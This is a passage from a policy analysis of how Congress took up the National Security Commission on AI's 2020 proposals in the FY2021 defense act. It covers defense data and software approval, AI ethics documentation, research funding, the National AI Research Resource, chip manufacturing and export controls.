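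Elise Stefanik noted that AI systems learn from data, but much of the military's data is classified, and companies worry about their rights to the data they share. Schmidt wanted a broad exemption for research, with safeguards for privacy and safety. Work described the start of Project Maven, a program that uses AI to sort through video so that analysts do not have to watch hours of it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told him the project could not go ahead because the training data was classified secret. Work asked what would happen if they declassified it, and they found they could do so easily without revealing any secrets.

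Work concluded that the JAIC and the department's chief data officer should have the authority to declassify data for AI. One success is a weak basis for such a broad power, especially since the JAIC would be judging the risk of releasing data it wanted to use. Congress was more cautious. Section 232 required the secretary to issue regulations within 180 days so that the JAIC's director could find, share and reuse data and models from across the department, but it did not give the director power to declassify them.

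### The July proposals on research and fielding

In July NSCAI addressed routine obstacles at the department's 63 laboratories. Researchers needed security approval for each piece of software on each network, and approval of outside products sometimes took more than a year. Many waited or settled for older tools. The commission proposed a shared library of approved AI software and a rule that approval in one part of the department would normally apply across all of it. An official who rejected another office's approval would have to explain why it was inadequate.

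Department policy already encouraged officials to accept each other's software approvals, but they had been slow to do so. They also had reason to be cautious, since one mistaken approval could expose many networks. To address this risk, the commission recommended monitoring software continuously while it ran and withdrawing approval if its behavior moved outside set limits. It also recommended a catalog of the department's data, and wanted leaders to reward the people in charge of data for sharing it, because their incentives at the time favored withholding it.

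Two proposals concerned money:

- Laboratory directors could pay for their own priorities with a charge on customers of up to 4 percent, so a $10,000 job would cost $10,400. Many charged less, and the law capped each infrastructure project at $6 million. The commission wanted a higher cap and suggested making the full charge compulsory, so that no laboratory would look expensive beside the others.
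- Defense budgets separate money for research, development and operations, although AI developers move back and forth between these stages. The department had chosen nine software programs to test a single budget category in 2021. The commission asked Congress to fund the test and wanted an early-stage research project added in 2022, because all nine were further along.

The commission proposed a classified annex to the National Defense Strategy with a plan for technologies that could solve specific military problems. The armed services would use AI in all their major exercises, and an existing innovation fund would support experiments by combat units. To automate office work, the department would list the most suitable tasks and encourage its organizations to use commercial products.

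The steering committee was supposed to manage the annex and oversee the experiments, so Congress weakened the July plan as well as the March one when it made the committee optional.

Section 234 of the act resembles the administrative proposal. It required the department to identify at least five uses for existing AI in areas such as personnel, auditing and purchasing, and then to test commercial technology for them. But the commissioners did not mention such a provision in their September testimony, and the similarity alone does not show that Congress adopted the proposal.

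### From ethical principles to working practice

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after advice from a board that Schmidt chaired. An engineer or a purchasing officer cannot tell from a principle such as "traceability" what to do, and the commission tried to address this with its March requests.

NSCAI recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence agencies include ethics in their general AI training. A purchasing officer who understood bias, for example, would be more likely to ask whether a product discriminated against particular groups. Homeland Security and the FBI would share their courses with state and local police. Two civilian science agencies would also assemble a board of outside experts, including social scientists and ethicists, to brief officials on new problems every year.

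The documentation request was more technical. The commission wanted one standard for all four parts of government, covering three levels:

- **Data:** what it is, how and why someone collected it, whom it came from and what uses are appropriate.
- **Models:** their parameters, their training, and the methods and results of their tests.
- **Systems:** how the data and models connect, and what problems those connections could cause.

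Good records let an auditor trace a bad result to its source and let officials decide who is responsible. They also let a model's new users check whether its developers tested it for a similar purpose. The commission noted that fairness has no single definition, so developers should state which one they used. Agencies would assess whether they had the resources for this work and ask Congress for help if they did not.

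The July "Key Considerations" paper covered the whole life of an AI system under five headings: American values and the rule of law, engineering practices, system performance, interaction between people and AI, and accountability and governance. Under each heading, NSCAI described current problems, recommended practices that agencies could adopt immediately, and listed future work. For example, the commission wanted the Defense Department to test each system for its particular use and to keep testing it after deployment, because it is hard to predict how an AI system will behave in an unfamiliar setting. A separate table matched the recommended practices to the department's own principles.

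The commission asked agency heads to adopt the paper's practices, check that staff followed them and update them over time. This was voluntary, and the commission drafted no legislation to require it.

Autonomous weapons received little attention in these requests, and none of the six March ethics recommendations dealt with them specifically. Schmidt told the subcommittee that the military "has a rule of human in the loop." The department's policy was looser, requiring appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each shot. When Langevin asked about international safeguards, Work mentioned United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and a meeting that week at which the JAIC had hosted officials from 13 democracies.

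### Bias and the limits of self-assessment

In his questions about facial recognition, Anthony Brown probed how much these measures would achieve. He was particularly worried about errors when the military or police use AI to choose targets. He acknowledged that the July memo had called for research on systems that work across languages and cultures, with special attention to diversity. But he thought a diverse research workforce was also necessary, and said historically black colleges and other minority-serving institutions received less than 0.5 percent of the $4.1 billion the Defense Department spent on university research.

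The commissioners mostly agreed with him. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Clyburn recalled trying an AI product that could not detect her face, and said design teams had to be inclusive from the start. Griffiths compared this to General Motors bringing in women to help design minivans. Schmidt suggested that better algorithms might remove some of the bias. When Brown asked the commission to advise a study of defense research at historically black colleges, Schmidt said yes.

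A more diverse team may notice a problem sooner, but it cannot replace measuring a system's error rates for different groups. The March documentation standard could have let buyers see those measurements. Yet in September Schmidt and colleagues cited only one House provision on ethics, section 248, which required the Defense Department to assess its own expertise. They supported it and asked Congress to extend it to the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and the FBI.

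Congress applied Section 235 of the act only to the Defense Department, but the section follows the March request closely enough to count as adopting it in altered form. The secretary had 180 days to assess whether the department had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to buy responsibly developed AI, whether its purchasing process encouraged or required staff to consult people with that expertise, and whether it should hire outside consultants. The assessment also had to include quantitative and qualitative measures of how much these experts took part, as the commission had asked.

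The narrower scope matters because the FBI and Homeland Security use AI on people inside the United States, where facial recognition errors can lead to wrongful suspicion or arrest. The assessment in Section 235 also covers the buyers rather than the products, so a department could employ ethicists and lawyers, consult them every time and still buy a system that misidentifies black and Asian faces.

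In section 233 of the act, Congress also created a board of outside advisers for the JAIC, whose duties included ethics. This board partly resembled the ethics board the commission had proposed, but it served only the Defense Department, the secretary chose all its members, and the commissioners had not cited it in their testimony.

### After the act

The JAIC reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2022, when the department merged it with other data and digital teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. The new office's first permanent head was a civilian, Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In August 2025 the department placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. That restored a layer of management between the department's main AI office and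 the deputy secretary, which the commission had tried to remove.

It is unclear whether the steering committee ever met. Section 236 did not require the secretary to report on it, and the provision expired in October 2024. The results of the section 235 assessment are also hard to check, because the law called for a briefing to the defense committees rather than a public report. The department had until the end of June 2021 to finish the assessment and another 30 days to brief the committees.

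Congress returned to the steering committee idea in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The emerging technology committee of 2020 had a broader subject, and the secretary could choose whether to create it.

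## Research funding, shared computing and microelectronics

The commission's research requests were much more expensive than its requests on staff and organization, most of which would have cost little. In March 2020 it asked Congress to roughly double non-defense AI research funding in one year, from the $973 million the administration had requested for fiscal year 2020 to about $2 billion for 2021. It wanted the money to pay for new research, not for existing projects relabeled as AI.

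| Recipient | Requested increase | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $450 million | $300 million for core AI grants, $100 million for AI research institutes, $50 million for chip research |
| Department of Energy | $300 million | AI research and computing, largely at the national laboratories |
| National Institutes of Health | $125 million | AI in medicine, including responses to pandemics |
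| Fellowships at four agencies | $100 million | Students and university researchers |
| NASA | $75 million | Autonomous operations in space |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $50 million | Testing methods and technical standards |

These amounts add up to $1.1 billion, including $121 million that the commission wanted to take from other defense spending. Of that $121 million, $100 million was part of Energy's share and would go to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and $21 million was fellowship money for Defense Department programs. The other $979 million would have brought non-defense AI research to about $1.95 billion. The fellowship total is approximate, since the individual programs in the commission's funding table add up to $109 million.

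The best evidence for the request was the good research that NSF could not afford to fund. In 2018 it spent $165 million on core AI research and left $185 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. In 2017 it spent $122 million and left $174 million unfunded. Universities could clearly have used more money immediately, although $300 million in new core grants was well above the 2018 shortfall.

The commission also wrote that federal funding for computer science had grown 12.7 percent in five years while tenure-track university positions grew 118 percent. The second figure probably overstates the growth of the field, because the analysis the commission cited counted advertised faculty openings rather than professors. The argument for NASA was even weaker, because the commission justified a large funding increase partly on the grounds that other agencies had recently received one and NASA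 had not.

NSCAI wanted agencies to put the new money into six areas where it thought private investment would fall short. These areas included methods for testing AI systems, machine learning that keeps working in adverse conditions, and the behavior of many AI systems interacting with each other and with people.

The administration had also promised to double non-defense AI research by 2022, but its budget would have cut other science to help pay for it. The administration proposed $350 million more for AI at NSF while cutting the agency's total budget by 6 percent. The commission objected that AI depends on advances in fields such as mathematics, and that much of AI's value comes from its use in other sciences.

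### What Congress authorized and what it paid for

The main research provisions of the FY2021 NDAA came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020. The House then added it to the defense bill as Division E. Senate amendment 2242 had similar aims.

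The commission was one of several supporters of the initiative. In August, the software trade group BSA (2020) praised section 5301(b), which directed NIST to start work on a framework for managing AI risks. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Advocating for Federal Investment in AI R&D* (2020) urged the armed services committees to keep the initiative in the final bill and authorize it for five years. Congress did both, and NIST published its risk framework in January 2023.

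For fiscal year 2021, the act authorized $868 million for AI at NSF, $200 million at the Department of Energy and $64 million at NIST. These were totals for each agency's AI work, but the commission had asked for increases. The act set no comparable amounts for the National Institutes of Health or NASA. Its authorizations for the three agencies rose each year through fiscal year 2025, the last year they covered.

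The authorization came too late to affect that year's budget because President Trump signed the 2021 appropriations on 27 December 2020, five days before the defense act became law. NSF's total budget rose by about $210 million, less than half of what the commission wanted for AI alone. The Energy Department's Office of Science received about $26 million more for all its work, while the commission had requested $150 million for AI there.

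Congress moved toward the commission's funding request but did not adopt it. Agencies later reported about $1.5 billion in non-defense AI research for 2021, up from $973 million but around half a billion dollars short of the target. It is hard to tell how much of the increase was new research, because agencies decide which projects count as AI.

By October, NSCAI had also proposed that agencies make long-term awards to let leading researchers pursue risky ideas without promising particular results, and separate awards for teams from several disciplines. It wanted the government to maintain public data sets and build shared test facilities for particular uses of AI.

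### The National AI Research Resource

Much AI research needs large amounts of computing power and carefully prepared data, and private companies hold most of both. In March 2020, NSCAI estimated that the computing for a leading model cost between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars, already more than most university researchers could afford. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, so the gap has grown much wider. The commission feared that universities would become worse at training researchers and that the country's research would shift toward whatever companies could sell.

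The commission proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing system where researchers and students could run experiments. The system would also store government data sets, and staff would help people use it. Researchers could run calculations on some sensitive data without removing it from the system. The commission left open whether the NAIRR should be a single cloud service or a network of several.

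Under the plan, NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead a task force of officials, academics and industry experts. The task force would have 180 days to decide who should own the resource, how to govern it, what it should offer and how to pay for it. An agency chosen through that study would then run a five-year pilot, with $25 million in the first year.

At the September hearing, Jim Langevin asked where the country was investing too much or too little in AI research. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Schmidt said the country was not over-invested in anything but was neglecting the infrastructure researchers needed. He argued that the proposed shared computing resource would help companies of 10 or 20 people as well as academics with a brilliant idea and no computers. The commission's draft bill mentioned only researchers and students.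 Opening the resource to companies would have increased demand and raised the question of which businesses deserved access.

Section 5107 of the House bill created the task force, and Schmidt and colleagues called it "a strong step in the right direction." The enacted law kept the provision as section 5106, with a definition of the resource that closely follows the commission's draft. The wording is good evidence of the commission's influence, but others also backed the idea. Stanford and 21 other universities had called for a national research cloud in March 2020, and members of both chambers introduced a separate task force bill that June.

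Congress adopted only the first step, requiring a plan. The act did not establish the pilot or provide the $25 million. It also gave the task force longer than 180 days and required it to consider security, privacy and civil liberties. The task force began work in June 2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023, recommending $2.6 billion over six years.

Critics thought the resource could strengthen the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. In 2021 two research organizations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that the government would probably rent much of the computing from a few large cloud companies. They said public money would then go to those companies, and researchers would become used to their tools. The commission's proposal was open to this objection because it relied on public-private partnerships to avoid the high initial cost of a government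 data center. Four of the commissioners also worked for companies that sold cloud services.

Supporters replied that researchers without the resource would still depend on those companies, but would have to pay for access themselves or go without. The government could also buy from several suppliers and use its own supercomputers. Stanford researchers who supported the idea found that public machines would be much cheaper for heavy, steady use, and recommended renting commercial capacity at first while building some public machines. The supporters' reply is good if Congress pays for public machines, but much weaker if the resource has to rely on donations.

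NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden, using existing federal computers and contributions from companies. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software. Hundreds of research projects have used the pilot. The Trump administration supported the resource in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations center. At the start of 2026 the resource was still a pilot, and Congress had not passed the bill, first introduced in 2023, that would establish it in law.

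### Trusted chips and a national strategy

The commission worried that the government and its contractors depended on foreign factories for the most advanced AI chips, because the United States could not produce, package and test them at scale. It also worried that the country could lose its technical lead as transistors became harder to shrink. The Defense Department had little power to change this as a customer, because by 2017 it bought only about 0.5 percent of the world's semiconductors.

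In March NSCAI supported split manufacturing, a plan from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that was cheaper than building a factory exclusively for the government, which would have cost about $20 billion. A company would make the basic circuit components of government chips on the same production line as its commercial chips. A secure line would then add the wiring that determines what each circuit does, and a secure facility would assemble and test the result. The company would share the cost, and its ordinary workers would never handle the most sensitive part of the design.

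The commission asked for money to survey possible sites. The survey would take 12 to 18 months and produce a firm cost estimate. The commission also wanted $50 million for a prototype package combining several AI chips, and it endorsed the administration's request for $597 million for the Defense Department's existing program on trusted microelectronics.

The largest research request was $500 million for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which had been spending $250 million to $300 million a year. The money would support alternatives to shrinking transistors, such as stacking chips vertically or sending signals with light. Companies were already designing chips for AI, but the commission expected the gains from specialization to diminish and doubted that companies would fund research with such a distant payoff. It also proposed a $20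 million prize competition run by the intelligence agencies' research office.

The commission wanted all this to be part of a national microelectronics strategy, written within 180 days. A panel from the White House and several departments would oversee the work. The strategy would also assess whether to build a national laboratory for microelectronics, which could give start-up companies access to design tools and factories they could not otherwise afford.

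Section 247 of the House defense bill and section 807 of the Senate bill both required a microelectronics strategy. Schmidt and colleagues preferred the House version because it included a panel from several agencies and an assessment of a national laboratory. They thought the Defense Department could not write a truly national strategy alone, although the commission's March plan had given the department the leading role.

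The final act largely settled this in the commission's favor. Section 9906 assigned the research strategy to a White House-led group of agencies. It also authorized a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research center with an investment fund for start-ups. The center resembled the proposed laboratory and incubator. But the White House did not publish the strategy until March 2024, more than three years after the act became law.

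### The CHIPS for America Act

Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, with a companion bill in the House. It offered federal grants for building chip factories in the United States, a much larger undertaking than the site survey and research programs in the March memo. NSCAI did not write the bill, but in July it welcomed it as "a substantial boost" to domestic manufacturing.

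The bill already had plenty of support by then. The Senate voted 96 to 4 to add a version of it to the defense bill as amendment 2244, and the House included its own version as section 1821. The two versions became Title XCIX of the enacted law. The Senate vote suggests that the provisions needed little help from the commission to pass.

The act created the grant program but didn't fund it. In October NSCAI asked Congress to fund the program fully and to add a 40 percent tax credit for chipmaking equipment and factories through 2024. The original CHIPS bill included a credit of that size, but the versions added to the defense bills left it out. Other committees handle tax law, so the defense bill was poorly suited to the credit.

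Congress provided the money in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research programs at the Commerce Department, and created a 25 percent tax credit. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for facilities that enter service in 2026 or later, if construction starts by the end of 2026.

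The Taiwanese company TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 with the help of a grant. The plant partly solves the supply problem the commission described, but it belongs to one foreign company and is not the secure production line the commission proposed.

The Trump administration has kept the program but changed its terms. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, largely in exchange for grants the company had not yet received. That month the Commerce Department also took back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit it had chosen to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. By the start of 2026, factory construction was continuing and the department was seeking shares in companies in return for funding. The research center, the part of the program closest to the commission's proposal, was in a much weaker position.

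### 5G and limits on foreign access

In March, NSCAI treated fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as urgent because AI systems would need them to exchange data, and because even close allies would not completely exclude equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It wanted the military to share more of its radio spectrum with commercial networks. It also endorsed a Senate bill that offered $750 million for research, including work on open radio networks, which can combine equipment from different manufacturers. Radio equipment accounts for 60 to 65 percent of the cost of owning a network, and Huawei's main advantage was its low prices.

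Section 9202 of the defense act created a fund for this purpose but again provided no money. The CHIPS and Science Act later provided $1.5 billion, twice what the Senate bill had proposed.

The July memo turned to what the United States should keep from its rivals. NSCAI thought broad export controls on AI software would fail, since much of it was freely available and strict rules could drive research overseas. Controls would work better on the machines that make advanced chips, because only a few companies could build them. The commission wanted any new control to meet three conditions:

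- It should cover a clearly defined item that rivals could not easily obtain elsewhere, and do little harm to American companies.
- It should have a strategic purpose that took account of how quickly a rival could develop a substitute.
- It should have the cooperation of allies that make the same item.

The Commerce Department needed little new authority to set export controls. A 2018 law had told it to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" to control, but almost two years later it had not named any. The commission recommended an executive order giving the department 120 days to publish proposed lists.

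The delay also weakened the screening of foreign investment, because those lists helped decide which deals companies had to report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The commission wanted Congress to let the Treasury require reports on AI investments by investors from China, Russia and other rivals, even when the investor would not gain control of the company. Trusted investors from allied countries would face an easier process. In September Schmidt and colleagues asked the House only that the microelectronics strategy include investment screening and targeted export controls, and did not press for the change in reporting rules.

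Later policy followed much of the July advice on equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. The American rules also covered powerful AI chips, which the commission had been willing to leave for later. The chip controls have been less stable, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

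### Protecting research without closing it

Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, asked at the hearing why the United States did not promise to lead the world in AI by 2029, one year before China's target. Schmidt replied that the country already led and had to stay ahead. He recommended that Congress list the technologies in which the country must lead, and offered the commission's help. His list was AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors, 5G and advanced manufacturing. He warned that such lists cause fights because researchers defend their own fields.

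Near the end, Larsen returned to the subject and asked how Congress could protect research appropriately, given the commission's principle that the country should not "overly securitize basic research." In the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Schmidt says the commissioners had largely agreed that it is very difficult to withhold algorithms or software, since competitors would discover or reproduce them anyway. He said specialized parts of the hardware supply chain deserved more protection.

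Schmidt's answer about exports was sensible and matched the July memo, but Larsen had asked about basic research. Schmidt did not say which projects universities should keep open or what precautions they should take with foreign partners. A few minutes earlier, he had told Langevin that when Americans invent something with dangerous uses, there should be "a moment of reflection" about whether to release it broadly. He did not say who would decide, or how it would help to withhold an algorithm that a competitor was likely to discover anyway.
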